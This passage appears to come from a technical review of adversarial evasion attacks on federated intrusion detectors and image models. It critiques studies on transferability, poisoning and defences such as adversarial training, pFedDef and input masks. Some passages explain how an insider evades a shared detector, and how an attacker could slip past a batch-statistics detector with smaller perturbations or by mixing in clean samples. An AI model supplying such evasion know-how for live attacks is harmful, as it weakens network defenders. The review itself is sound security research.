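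The causes are also difficult to separate. Going from ten clients to 100 cuts each client's data from 5,000 images to 500, so it changes local training as well as the number of models to combine. The effect of averaging is similarly hard to isolate, because transfer also fell with more clients per round when the server used Krum, a rule designed to resist poisoning. In its standard form, Krum keeps the single update closest to its neighbours instead of averaging. If the researchers used that form, something other than averaging must explain at least part of the trend. For example, the server might pick a more typical update when it has more to choose from.

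The trends also appeared on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet, so they are not peculiar to CIFAR-10.

### Why federated surrogates still succeed

These correlations seem at first to contradict the 99.8% transfer rate between federated models, because if federation makes a target harder to fool, a federated target should resist every surrogate to some extent.

The correlations probably measure how far the target has moved from a centrally trained surrogate. Suppose central training produces a linear detector with weights (5, 0), mild federated training produces (4, 3), and harsher federated training, with more clients and less even data, produces (3, 4). The cosine between the surrogate's weights and the target's falls from 0.8 to 0.6, so examples from the central surrogate transfer less well. But an attacker who imitates the harsher training might also end up near (3, 4),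 where the cosine is close to 1, in which case the target would be no more robust than before.

Li and colleagues advise attackers to train their surrogates with federated learning and defenders to average more clients per round. They tested the advice to defenders only against attackers whose surrogates were not federated. The experiments don't show whether averaging more clients would still help against a federated surrogate, or whether an attacker with 20 clients' data could imitate a federation of 100 closely enough for adversarial examples to transfer.

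No replication appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. The closest later work is the FedProx study by Xiong and colleagues, in which the attacker's surrogate came from the same federation as the target. Attacks on undefended clients almost always succeeded, even when the clients' data were uneven. This is consistent with the idea that uneven data offer little protection against a well-matched surrogate.

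### The lower bound

Li and colleagues also offer a theorem about transfer from a centrally trained surrogate to a FedAvg target. Under its assumptions, their measure of transferability, R, is the cosine between the two models' weights, which for simple models is the gradient alignment discussed earlier. The theorem puts a lower limit on its expected value:

E[R] ≥ 2μ(γ + T − 1)·‖θ*‖² / [4κ(B + C) + μ²γκ·d²],

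where

B = Σ p_k²·σ_k² + 6LΓ + 8(E − 1)²G² and C = 4E²G² / K.

Here θ* is the centralised model's weights, T is the number of training steps, E is the number of local steps between averages, and K is the number of clients averaged per round. Γ measures how much the clients' data differ, and d² is the expected squared distance from θ* after the first step. G bounds the size of the gradients, σ_k² is the noise in client k's gradients, and p_k is that client's weight in the average. L and μ bound the curvature of the loss, κ = L/μ, and γ is the larger of 8κ and E.

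More uneven data increase Γ, which lowers the bound. Central training has no differences between clients and no long stretches of local training, so its bound is higher. Li and colleagues take this as support for their finding that examples from a central surrogate transfer less well to federated models.

A lower guaranteed cosine for federated targets doesn't show that federation reduces transfer. Suppose the theorem guarantees a cosine of at least 0.3 for a federated target and at least 0.6 for a centralised one. The actual cosines could be 0.9 and 0.7, which would make the federated target easier to fool. Showing that federation reduces transfer would require an upper bound on the cosine for federated targets that is below the cosine for centralised ones.

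As a toy example of what else the formula implies, let μ, L, G, d² and ‖θ*‖ all equal 1, with no gradient noise and 100 training steps. The federated targets take five local steps between averages, and the centralised target is a single client that takes one.

| Target | Γ | K | Lower bound on the cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated | 0 | 10 | 0.38 |
| Federated, more clients averaged | 0 | 100 | 0.41 |
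| Federated, uneven data | 10 | 10 | 0.27 |
| Centralised | 0 | 1 | 8.9 |

Averaging more clients raises the bound, because K appears only in the denominator of C. If actual transfer followed the bound, averaging more clients would make federated models easier to fool, but in the experiments transfer fell. The appendix does not address this discrepancy, and the paper's defense of averaging relies on a separate theorem.

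The last row is impossible because no cosine can exceed 1. The federated bounds eventually have the same defect. The first exceeds 1 after 273 training steps and keeps growing with T.

The theorem's proof assumes that the federated model's excess loss is at least ‖θ′‖·‖θ*‖, where θ′ is the model's weights and θ* is the optimal weights. If training succeeds and θ′ reaches θ*, the excess loss is zero but the product is ‖θ*‖², so the assumption fails for a well-trained model. The proof also uses a loss, θᵀXᵀXθ, that is smallest when every weight is zero, and a zero vector has no direction to compare. The theorem therefore adds nothing to the experimental evidence, either for uneven data or for federation in general.

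### Averaging as a way to reduce variance

The separate theorem about averaging is sounder, but it describes a simpler situation. If n models train independently and a system averages their outputs, the expected squared error on an adversarial example x′ is

error = bias² + variance / n.

The bias is the error of the average of endlessly many retrained models, and the variance is how much individual models scatter around that average. With a squared bias of 0.5 and a variance of 0.2, a single model has an error of 0.70, an average of ten has 0.52 and an average of 100 has 0.502. Most of the benefit comes from the first few models, and averaging does not remove the bias. Good transfer attacks are designed to exploit weaknesses that all the models have learned. When an alteration does this, the bias is large and averaging barely helps.

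FedAvg also breaks both conditions. It averages weights rather than outputs, and its clients are not independent, because they all start each round from the same global model. If the ten models' outputs had a correlation of 0.8, the error would fall to 0.66 instead of 0.52. So the theorem makes it plausible that averaging helps somewhat, but it doesn't explain correlations as strong as −0.8.

### What could carry over to traffic

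The attack doesn't depend on anything specific to images. A malicious client in a federated intrusion detector would have its own labelled flows and would know the federation's features and label set, which are most of what an outsider has to guess. It should also be possible to train the surrogate as a small federation on flows, since any group of clients can run FedAvg among themselves.

The amount of data an attacker needs could be quite different for intrusion detectors than for image classifiers. With 1% of CIFAR-10, the plain attack succeeded about 3% of the time, while Zhang and colleagues succeeded at least 90% of the time on traffic with a random 1% of the target's training set. Telling benign flows from malicious ones in a benchmark is much easier than telling ten kinds of object apart, so a small sample may be enough to train a good surrogate. However, the two techniques that helped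 the smallest groups have no obvious counterpart for flows. Rotating an image doesn't change what it shows, but changing a flow's features at random may break the relations between them, and flow features have no standard pretrained model comparable to those for ImageNet.

A random 1% of all traffic is also very different from the traffic of 1% of the clients. In the main image tests, every client had a fair sample of all ten classes. Suppose instead that only five of 100 networks have ever seen backdoor traffic. A malicious group that controls 20 networks chosen at random has a 32% chance of including none of those five, and a single malicious client has a 95% chance of not being one of them. The group could generate backdoor traffic, but it could not as easily reproduce the other members' benign traffic, which an evasive flow has to resemble. The tests with uneven data don't show how much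 this matters, because their surrogates were trained on everything or, in some of the averaging tests, on 30 clients' data.

An attacker could realistically control 20% of the clients only in some federations. Xiong and colleagues criticise poisoning research for assuming that attackers control 10% to 25% of clients, which could mean more than 10 million users for a service like Gboard. The same objection applies if a provider trains one detector across millions of home gateways. In a federation of ten companies, however, one dishonest member is 10% of the clients, and in the ten-client image test that share was enough for a transfer rate above 60%.

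The effects of client count, uneven data and averaging are also untested on traffic in these experiments, as are federations that combine decision trees instead of averaging weights. Even if uneven data did reduce transfer between traffic models, it would also make the federation miss more unaltered attacks. In the tests by Belarbi and colleagues, federated detectors trained on very uneven traffic scored far below a centralised one.

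## Tests on federated intrusion detectors

Few studies have tested adversarial examples against a federated detector trained on network data. The most detailed one uses messages sent inside a car. Others use Edge-IIoTset, a benchmark of traffic from connected sensors and industrial devices, and were mostly designed to test a defence rather than whether federation makes evasion easier.

### A forest shared among cars

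Aliyu, Van Engelenburg and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Detection of Adversarial Examples in Blockchain-Based Federated Forest In-Vehicle Network Intrusion*, attacked a federated random forest that monitors a car's controller area network (CAN). The CAN carries messages between the units that control the engine, the brakes and other parts, and has no built-in protection against malicious messages. The data, from a Kia Soul, contain more than 2 million attack-free messages and about 2.2 million from three attacks: denial of service, "fuzzy" (random messages) and impersonation of a legitimate unit.

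Carmakers keep the meaning of the messages secret, so the detector relies on timing. It measures the intervals between messages with the same identifier, takes 1,000 intervals at a time, converts them to frequencies and computes nine statistics, including the minimum, the maximum and three kinds of entropy. The forest uses these statistics to label the traffic as attack-free or as one of the three attacks.

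Five to 20 vehicles each train a forest on their own data and put it in a shared file store. A blockchain, a ledger that is hard to alter, holds a hash of each forest. The hash is a short fingerprint that no longer matches if someone changes the file. Users download the forests and combine them. The hashes protect a forest only after its owner has stored it, so they can't be used to detect training on corrupted data. They also don't protect against evasion.

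On unaltered samples, the five-vehicle forest had a precision of 0.976, a recall of 0.975 and an F1-score of 0.975. The F1-score fell to 0.940 with 20 vehicles, which Aliyu and colleagues attribute to each vehicle having less training data.

### Examples from three surrogates

The attacker knew the nine features but not the type of model, and made adversarial examples on a neural network, a support vector machine (SVM) and a decision tree. The neural network examples came from FGSM, with changes of 0.01 to 0.50 per feature, and from JSMA. The SVM attack moves a sample straight towards the decision boundary. The tree attack finds the nearest leaf with a different label and changes the feature that separates the two paths.

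Under attack, the five-vehicle forest's precision fell as low as 0.12, its recall to 0.18 and its F1-score to 0.14. The tree's examples left the scores at about 0.3 to 0.4, while JSMA had almost no effect. JSMA concentrates on a few features, whereas FGSM shifts all nine, so JSMA's weak effect resembles the finding by Demontis and colleagues that random forests resist attacks that change few features. The tree attack also changes few features, but it may have worked because it pushes samples across thresholds that other trees are likely to use. Aliyu and colleagues report only the forest's scores, so these figures are not transfer rates.

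These figures also don't measure evasion, because the adversarial attacks were designed only to cause a wrong label. Under FGSM, the forest labelled most samples as denial of service, and an impersonation attack with that label still raises an alarm. Denial-of-service messages make up about 15% of the recordings. If the test samples had the same proportions, a forest that gave every sample this label would be about 15% accurate, which is close to the 18% accuracy under attack. Much of the lost accuracy may therefore have come from false alarms and confusion between types of attack, rather than missed attacks.

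### Altered statistics, not altered messages

The attacker edited the nine statistics without sending any messages. Some of the resulting combinations may be impossible. For example, if a window's minimum is 8 and its maximum is 12, raising the minimum by 3 and lowering the maximum by 3 gives a minimum of 11 and a maximum of 9. A real attacker would have to time the messages so that all nine statistics came out as planned, while other units kept sending their own.

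Some of the changes were also large. If a feature runs from 0 to 1, a change of 0.36 is over a third of its range. FGSM did little damage with changes below about 0.1. Aliyu and colleagues say further work must establish which changes the CAN protocol would allow. Large changes may explain why examples from a neural network fooled this forest, while such examples almost never fooled tree models in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

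The attacker's samples came from the same distribution as the target's, which here means the same car. Some 4 million messages would fill only a few thousand non-overlapping windows of 1,000 intervals, but the forest had about 80,000 training samples, so the windows probably overlapped. If so, the surrogates could have learned from nearly the same samples as the target.

The experiment also does not isolate the effect of federation, because the researchers did not test a centrally trained forest on the same examples. They varied the number of users from five to 40, but this only divided the test samples among more copies of the same forest. They did not repeat the attack on the 20-vehicle forest. Doing so might have shown whether more contributors make a forest harder to fool.

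### Detecting examples in batches

To detect the attack, Aliyu and colleagues compared batches of incoming samples with clean ones, using the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD = max over f of [ average of f(clean) − average of f(incoming) ].

Here f can be any of a family of smooth functions of the nine features. If one of these functions averages 0.7 on the clean batch and 0.3 on the incoming batch, the MMD is at least 0.4. The detector rejects the incoming batch if a difference as large as the observed one would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

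The table shows the results for batches that mixed all traffic classes and the results of retraining. The MMD between two clean batches was 0.023.

| Examples | Forest's accuracy | MMD | Batch size needed | Recognised after retraining on FGSM and SVM | Recognised after retraining on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 0.29 | 17.9% | 0.195 | not detected | 96.1% | 96.4% |
| FGSM, 0.36 | 17.9% | 0.252 | 100 | 96.3% | 96.5% |
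| FGSM, 0.50 | 19.6% | 0.403 | 50 | 95.9% | 96.0% |
| SVM | 20.6% | 0.252 | 100 | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Decision tree | 33.9% | 0.060 | not detected | 0.7% | 90.1% |
| JSMA | 97.5% | 0.019 | not detected | 0.1% | 0.2% |

When a batch contained only one class of traffic, 50 samples were usually enough to detect the stronger FGSM attacks and the SVM attack. The detector still missed most examples from the decision tree attack. It found only the altered denial-of-service samples, and only in batches of 500.

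An attacker who knew about this detector could easily avoid it. FGSM did as much damage with a change of 0.29 as with 0.36, but the detector missed the smaller change. The attacker could also mix altered samples with clean ones. Detection of the SVM's examples became less reliable once clean samples made up just over 10% of the batch. Even a correct alarm doesn't identify which samples in the batch are adversarial.

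### Retraining the forest

Aliyu and colleagues therefore retrained the forest with an extra class, "adversarial". With FGSM and SVM examples in this class, the forest detected about 96% of the FGSM examples and nearly all of the SVM ones, and its overall accuracy was 97.6%. Their headline claim of more than 96% accuracy comes from these results.

The paper also reports that detection of JSMA examples fell by 97 percentage points, but a change in scoring probably accounts for most of the drop. Before retraining, an altered denial-of-service sample counted as detected if the forest still labelled it denial of service. Afterwards it counted only if the forest labelled it adversarial, although either label would raise an alarm. The same problem makes it impossible to tell how many of the tree's examples evaded the retrained forest.

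Including the tree's examples in the new class raised their recognition rate to 90.1%. But this retraining also included JSMA examples, and overall accuracy fell to 63.3%. JSMA examples were hardly distinguishable from clean ones, so the forest may have had to learn two labels for almost the same input. The tests also reused examples made before the retraining, so they don't show how the retrained forest would do against an attacker who adapted to it.

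### FGSM and PGD against averaged models

*Zero-Trust Agentic Federated Learning for Secure IIoT Defense Systems* (Singh, Roy and So, 2025) compared several federated methods under attack, apparently all on Edge-IIoTset. Each of the 100 clients had three random classes of traffic and between 500 and 5,000 samples. The model combined convolutional and recurrent layers. FLTrust and FLAME, like Krum, are designed to resist poisoning. ZTA-FL is the researchers' own system and includes adversarial training.

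| Training method | No attack | FGSM, 0.10 | 20-step PGD, 0.05 | 20-step PGD, 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 94.2% | 71.2% | 79.8% | 63.9% |
| FedProx | 95.1% | 73.8% | 81.3% | 65.7% |
| Krum | 93.8% | 69.7% | 78.6% | 62.3% |
| FLTrust | 96.1% | 76.8% | 83.9% | 69.2% |
| FLAME | 96.4% | 78.2% | 84.8% | 70.8% |
| ZTA-FL | 97.8% | 89.3% | 90.7% | 84.7% |

The methods rank in the same order in every column of the paper's table, so the higher-ranked ones may simply have produced better detectors overall, rather than detectors that are harder to fool because of how they were federated. The paper claims gains over FedAvg of 12.4% under FGSM and 15.8% under 20-step PGD, but its table shows gains of 18.1 and 20.8 percentage points.

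These figures are accuracies over several classes, so false alarms and confusion between attacks also lower them. The experiment also seems to be white-box, with gradients taken from the model under attack. If so, it does not measure transfer. Singh and colleagues first compressed the traffic features into 40 weighted combinations. If the attack changed those combinations, each step altered many of the original features at once, with no guarantee that real traffic could have the resulting values. They did not train a centralised detector for comparison.

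Ennaji, El Hajla and colleagues (2025) used the same dataset in *Adversarially robust federated deep learning models for intrusion detection in IoT*. (A different group proposed the Transferability Feasibility Score.) Five clients with IID data trained a small neural network with FedAvg, in two rounds of 25 local passes each. The researchers ran PGD at several strengths against this model and an adversarially trained version, and report that the adversarially trained version was significantly more robust. Both models were federated, so the comparison shows the effect of adversarial training, not of federation.

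For training, they limited PGD's changes to 0.3, following image research that considered this strong enough to challenge a model without making the image unrecognisable. That standard is a poor guide for traffic. They scaled each feature to a standard deviation of 1, so a change of 0.3 can again be large for a short connection.

An attacker might also obtain surrogate data by reconstructing clients' traffic from the updates they send. FedDef defends against this by having clients send gradients computed from substitute data. According to the review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), FedDef lowered accuracy by at most 2.6 percentage points, and with it in place the attacker's traffic scored above the Kitsune detector's alarm threshold. This suggests that leaked updates can help attackers evade detection, but the test measured how useful the stolen data was rather than how robust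 a federated model is.

*Federated Learning for Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) compares a federated model with a centralised one, which these studies do not, though it uses energy readings rather than network traffic. FGSM and PGD, both at a strength of 0.5, succeeded more often against the federated model. But that model was also less accurate on clean data, so it may have been easier to fool because it was a weaker detector. Random noise had little effect on either model, which suggests that the attacks worked because of the direction of the changes and not just their size.

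### Why most robustness research is about poisoning

Recent research on the robustness of federated intrusion detectors concentrates on poisoning. *SecureDyn-FL* (Soomro, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) considers a server that tries to infer clients' data and clients that send harmful updates, but not evasion. Its system encrypts the updates and looks for abnormal ones. On N-BaIoT, the system reached up to 99.01% accuracy, and the tests included federations in which half the clients were malicious. The clients share the layers that extract features, but each has a personalised classifier, so these detectors would suit a test of whether adversarial examples transfer between personalised models.

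*BRFID* (September 2026) also studies poisoning. One of three clients reversed the labels of up to 60% of its training data. The accuracy of that client's own trees fell from 99.96% to 84.33%, but the combined forest's accuracy changed by no more than 0.02 percentage points because the honest clients' trees outvoted the attacker's. An insider who wants to evade the forest later would have no reason to reverse labels, and so would not cause the drop in accuracy that the researchers propose to monitor as a warning signal.

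*BRFID* cites a 2026 systematic review by Bunko, Johnstone and colleagues for the claim that robustness to poisoning is the field's critical open gap, and that existing work assumes honest clients and never tests malicious ones. As *BRFID* states it, this is too strong, because *FedMADE* (2024) had already tested poisoning in a federated detector with up to 40% of clients compromised, and *BRFID* itself describes an earlier defence against poisoning on CIC-IDS2017. The claimed gap also concerns corrupted training, not evasion of the finished detector.

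Adversarial examples also appear in poisoning research. In *WeiDetect* (2025), a malicious client alters traffic with FGSM or PGD, keeps the samples that the current global model misclassifies, and adds them to its training data to corrupt the next model. The first two steps are an insider evasion attack. A study could measure how easily a client can evade its own federation's detector by reporting the share of altered malicious samples that the global model classifies as benign.

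Defences against poisoning may not stop evasion, because an evasive client can train honestly. When Singh and colleagues added their poisoning-resistant aggregation to a basic federated detector, accuracy under poisoning rose from 67.8% to 91.4%, but accuracy on adversarial examples rose only from 71.2% to 72.8%.

### An experiment that would isolate federation

To measure what federation does to transfer, researchers would have to train several targets on the same traffic, with the same features and model architecture, and change one thing at a time:

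| Target | How it uses the traffic | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | Pools it | – | – |
| FedAvg, mixed data | Divides it at random among clients | Centralised | Federated training |
| FedAvg, real division | Leaves each network's traffic with that network | FedAvg, mixed data | Uneven data |
| Personalised | Same division, with a different model for each client | FedAvg, real division | Personalisation |
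| Local | Trains each network's model alone | Personalised | Sharing a model |

The surrogate's data should come from a network outside the federation in one set of tests and from a member in another. Each attacker would need both a centralised and a federated surrogate, because Li and colleagues found on images that a federated target resisted adversarial examples from centralised surrogates much better than those from federated ones.

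The targets should also be about equally good detectors. In *PVBRF-ID* (2026), a study of poisoning in oilfield networks, FedAvg reached an average F1-score of 0.706 across classes over ten runs with different random seeds, compared with 0.716 for centralised training and 0.536 for local training. The centralised and federated scores are close enough for a fair comparison, but local detectors that weak would already miss many unaltered attacks.

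To reduce this problem, the researchers could set every detector's threshold to flag, say, 1% of benign flows and use only malicious flows that all the targets detect before alteration. They would then report the transfer rate and the share of all malicious flows that evade each target. They could also test random changes of the same size to see how much of the effect would occur without an adversarial method.

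Testing more flows would not make up for training too few models, because results may vary from one trained pair to another. Suppose the transfer rate is on average 10 percentage points lower for the federated target, and this difference has a standard deviation of 12 points between runs. With ten runs, the 95% confidence interval is 10 ± 8.6 points, which just excludes zero. With three runs, it is 10 ± 30 points, and the experiment could not show whether federation had raised or lowered the transfer rate.

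A first version could alter features, as long as it kept related features consistent. The final version would have to send altered packets through each site's own extractor and confirm that the attack still worked, for example that a scan still found the open ports.

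## Defences that reduce transfer

To first order, a step of length e on the surrogate raises the target's loss by about e · ‖g_T‖ · cos θ. A defender can shrink ‖g_T‖ by making the target less sensitive to small changes, or shrink cos θ by making the target less similar to the surrogate. A defender can also reject inputs that look altered, without fixing the model's weaknesses. Researchers have tested the federated defences below on images and news text, and the input checks on network traffic.

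### Adversarial training in a federation

Adversarial training looks for weights θ that keep the loss low even under the worst change the attacker is allowed to make:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(h_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where h_θ is the model and S is the set of allowed changes. In practice, PGD stands in for the inner maximisation.

Kim and colleagues credit a 2020 paper by Zizzo and others with first combining adversarial training with federated learning. The method follows FedAvg, but before training in each round, each client uses its copy of the global model to alter some of its data with PGD. The client keeps the correct labels and trains on the altered and unaltered data together.

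The main drawback of adversarial training is the extra computation. If a client alters half of its 10,000 flows with ten PGD steps, making the examples takes 50,000 gradient calculations on top of the 10,000 for an ordinary training pass, or six times the work in total. Making new examples only every tenth round lowers the average to 1.5 times the ordinary work, but the examples become out of date as the model changes.

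Some evidence on adversarial training comes from network traffic, though not from a federation. For the doctoral thesis *Protecting network intrusion detection systems from evasion attacks* (2022–23), Debicha trained a neural network on NSL-KDD, an old intrusion benchmark. PGD cut its accuracy from 99.61% to 8.85%. Adversarial training made the network more robust but slightly less accurate on unaltered traffic, and a strong enough attack still did considerable damage. Raising the share of adversarial examples in the training data from 30% to 90% had no consistent effect, so a client might save computation by making fewer of them.

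### Why it helps less against insiders

Kim and colleagues repeated their insider and outsider attacks on adversarially trained models. Each client altered half its data, using the same budget and number of steps as the attack. The table gives the victims' average accuracy.

| Data | Adversarially trained method | No attack | Insider | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FedAvg | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
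| | Local | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| | pFedDef | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| CelebA | FedAvg | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| | Local | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| | pFedDef | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Fake News | FedAvg | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| | Local | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| | pFedDef | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised FedAvg's accuracy under attack from 0.02 to 0.77 against outsiders, but only from 0.00 to 0.30 against insiders. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 13 percentage points. On the Fake News dataset, it gave no protection against insiders.

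The earlier linear detectors show why. A malicious flow scores 2 on a model whose weight vector has length 5, so an insider needs a step of 0.40 to evade detection, and an outsider with a cosine of 0.6 needs 0.67. Suppose adversarial training halves the weights but the flow still scores 2. The insider now needs 0.80 and the outsider 1.33. If the attacker's budget is 1, the training stops the outsider but not the insider, who still has the right direction and can take the longer step within the budget.

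The outsider in these tests was probably weaker than a real one could be. Its surrogate apparently had no adversarial training, whereas the insider attacked the hardened model itself. An outsider who knew of the defence might do better with an adversarially trained surrogate, given the results of *Defense That Attacks* on images.

### Sharing attacks between clients

A client that trains only on its own adversarial examples may remain vulnerable to other kinds. Two early defences address this by sharing either attack methods or the examples themselves.

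*FDA3* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence that shares attack methods among industrial devices. A cloud server keeps a library of known attacks and assigns some to each device. The device alters its own data with these attacks and sends the resulting gradients to the server, which averages the gradients from all devices and updates the common model. Each device therefore gains some resistance to attacks that only other devices have trained on.

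In a simulation, ten devices had 100 images each, and each of five attacks was given to two devices. On handwritten digits, the shared model was 13.5 percentage points more accurate against DeepFool than a model trained locally on DeepFool alone, and only 0.08 points less accurate on unaltered images than the original model. Against SIMBA, an attack left out of training, it was 73.8% accurate, compared with 71.9% for one device that trained on all five attacks. But the federation had ten times as many original images as that device, which could explain the two-point difference. Having more original images could also explain why accuracy against SIMBA on CIFAR-10 rose from 42.2% with ten devices to 49.1% with 50.

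The attacker in these tests had the original model but none of the retrained versions. Song and colleagues assume that extracting a model from a device takes longer than the interval between updates. This assumption fails for an insider who can read the model, because the insider receives every update.

Their labelling procedure would also be risky in an intrusion detector. Devices collect inputs that the model classifies with high confidence and use its predictions as the correct labels. If the detector confidently labelled a malicious flow benign, the device would train on that flow, and on altered versions of it, as benign traffic.

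*Ensemble Federated Adversarial Training with Non-IID data* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes EFAT, a method in which clients share adversarial examples. The server trains an initial model on a public dataset and gives each client part of that dataset. Each client uses PGD to make adversarial examples from its part and exchanges them with the other clients. It then trains on its private data and the adversarial examples from all clients, and the server averages the models. No private data leave the clients, because the exchanged examples all come from public data.

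On the most uneven split of CIFAR-10, EFAT was more accurate than ordinary federated adversarial training against ten-step PGD (71.5% versus 65.1%), with a smaller lead against 20-step PGD (67.5% versus 64.6%). It was also slightly more accurate on unaltered images (74.7% versus 72.5%). However, a version that used the public images without altering them reached 81.2% on unaltered images, so EFAT's robustness still came with some loss of accuracy.

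Another test more closely resembles detectors on different networks, because four clients held different collections of digits and the attacker trained a model on a fifth. When the attacker's collection was synthetic digits, full EFAT raised accuracy under attack from 61.8% to 85.8%. A version that used unaltered public images reached 78.1%, so about two-thirds of the gain came from the extra data. In two of the five arrangements, a simpler version did better than full EFAT.

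Luo and colleagues tested only attackers who lacked the clients' model, reasoning that attackers normally do not know its weights, so their tests do not cover insiders. A federation of intrusion detectors would also need public traffic similar to its members' own, and a hostile member could send the others falsely labelled examples.

### A learned mask on the input

Xiong and colleagues (August 2026) add a filter in front of each client's model. It uses singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each multiplied by a strength called a singular value. For an input x,

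x = UΣVᵀ, and the filtered input is U(Σ ⊙ M)Vᵀ,

where Σ holds the strengths, U and V hold the patterns, and M is a mask that multiplies each strength by a learned number.

For example, a two-by-two image with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) combines two patterns. The first, in which all the pixels are equal, has strength 4. The second, which separates the diagonal from the rest, has strength 2. Halving the second strength changes the rows to (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5), which reduces the contrast between the diagonal and the other pixels. An attack that exploits this contrast becomes weaker.

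Each client learns its mask and its model weights together, minimising

α · (loss on unaltered data) + (1 − α) · (loss on adversarial data) + (μ/2)·‖w − w_t‖²,

with α at 0.5 and the usual FedProx penalty at the end. The server then averages the weights. Xiong and colleagues hope this will make clients' features both more robust and more distinctive. The mask mainly targets sensitivity, though, and nothing in the objective rewards a client for differing from the others.

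The table compares their method with federated adversarial training alone. Accuracy under attack is the average over four attacks, calculated from the individual results. Without a defence, it was below 1% throughout.

| Data and network | Unaltered: no defence | Unaltered: adversarial training | Unaltered: with mask | Under attack: adversarial training | Under attack: with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
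| CIFAR-10, IID, VGG11 | 94.5% | 93.5% | 92.6% | 81.3% | 83.0% |
| CIFAR-10, IID, WRN28 | 88.7% | 86.0% | 86.4% | 80.1% | 83.3% |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID, VGG11 | 87.0% | 86.1% | 83.6% | 47.3% | 52.1% |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID, WRN28 | 75.6% | 74.5% | 77.5% | 47.0% | 56.0% |
| SVHN, IID, VGG11 | 97.8% | 95.7% | 95.7% | 45.8% | 51.1% |
| SVHN, IID, WRN28 | 96.5% | 95.7% | 95.5% | 56.3% | 58.8% |
| SVHN, non-IID, VGG11 | 95.3% | 93.6% | 94.1% | 28.8% | 30.6% |
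| SVHN, non-IID, WRN28 | 92.5% | 90.8% | 92.0% | 24.0% | 26.2% |

Adversarial training provides most of the protection, and the mask adds between 2 and 9 points. Uneven data have a much larger effect than the mask. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training alone left the clients about 80% accurate under attack with IID data but only 47% with non-IID data. Uneven data may make models differ in ways that hinder transfer, but any such benefit was far smaller here than the damage to the defence.

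Xiong and colleagues call the method efficient but give no running times, even though decomposing every input adds computation to adversarial training. They also did not test the method against an attacker who adapted to the mask.

Applying the singular-value mask to flow records is not straightforward. A list of 78 features is a matrix with one row, which has only one singular value, so the mask could only scale the whole record. A detector could instead stack the features of successive packets into a matrix, but someone would have to test whether the resulting patterns separate fragile from robust information.

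### Personalised models with adversarial training

Nowroozi and colleagues suggest using the poor transfer of adversarial examples between architectures as a defence, but clients in a FedAvg federation must share an architecture so that their models can be averaged. Averaging more clients per round reduced transfer from centralised surrogates on images, but it doesn't help against an insider who has the averaged model.

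Kim and colleagues' *pFedDef* combines adversarial training with FedEM, in which clients share several component models and each client mixes them with its own weights. Every few rounds, each client uses its current personalised model to make new adversarial examples. The clients then train the components on the enlarged datasets, and the server averages each component separately. The tests used three components, so each client had to train and exchange three models instead of one.

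Some clients may lack the computing power to make their share of adversarial examples. pFedDef therefore asks better-equipped clients with similar data to make more. If G is the intended share of adversarial data, and client c alters a share F_c of its |D_c| samples, the method looks for shares that minimise

Σ over m of | Σ over c of (F_c − G) · |D_c| · π_cm |,

where π_cm is the weight of component m in client c's mixture. Suppose two clients have equal amounts of data and the same mixture, and G is 0.5. If the first can alter only 20% of its data, the second should alter 80%. In the CIFAR-10 tests, this redistribution helped most when few clients had resources to spare.

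Kim and colleagues report a relative robustness gain of at least 60% over federated adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under insider attack rose from 0.30 to 0.48, a gain of 18 percentage points, or 60% in relative terms. It rose from 0.18 to 0.35 on CelebA and from 0.00 to 0.52 on Fake News, where the relative gain is undefined.

On CIFAR-10, pFedDef's gain came with a loss of 14 points of accuracy on unaltered images and 15 points against attacks by outsiders. On CelebA, it was as accurate as ordinary federated adversarial training on unaltered images but 8 points worse against outsiders. A federation worried only about outsiders would therefore do better with ordinary federated adversarial training on both datasets.

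It's not clear how much of the gain comes from the models being different. On CIFAR-10, adding adversarial training to FedEM increased the average gap between clients' boundaries in the adversarial direction from 4.48 to 32.7, but increased gradient disagreement only from 0.78 to 0.85. Adversarial training tends to push boundaries away from the data, which can widen the gap by itself. If two boundaries at distances of 2 and 3 move out to 14 and 21, the gap grows from 1 to 7 even if the models' gradients are as well aligned as before.

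Averaging the alterations of several insiders strengthened the attack on FedEM but did not help against pFedDef. Averaging is a fairly weak way to combine attacks, however, because alterations in opposite directions cancel. An insider who knew of the defence could instead look for one alteration that raised the loss of all three components, but the experiment did not test this.

When clients of an adversarially trained FedAvg federation continued to train their copies of the model on local data, their robustness against insiders rose to about the same level as pFedDef's. This method is simpler because it needs no extra components, and a client could avoid overfitting by stopping when its accuracy on held-out data began to fall.

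### Detecting and rejecting altered traffic

A defender can also try to recognise adversarial examples when they arrive. TIKI-TAKA's query detector can't detect a pure transfer attack, because the attacker makes the examples offline without querying the target. The batch test of Aliyu and colleagues doesn't identify which inputs in a batch are adversarial. The methods below test each flow separately.

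In *Detect & Reject for Transferability of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Debicha, Debatty and colleagues (2021) studied adding a third label, "adversarial", to a detector that already labels traffic as normal or malicious. The defender makes adversarial examples from its training data, gives them the new label, and retrains the detector to distinguish all three classes. The detector then rejects any flow it labels adversarial.

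In Debicha's experiment, the attacker's neural network was trained on one half of the NSL-KDD training data and five other types of detector were trained on the other half. FGSM and PGD examples made on the network reduced the accuracy of all five detectors, though the decision tree and random forest were least affected. A majority vote of the five was also vulnerable. Adding the third label, with PGD examples for training, made all five detectors more robust. However, the attacker made the examples on an ordinary two-label network, so they were not designed to avoid the new label.

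### Three defences compared

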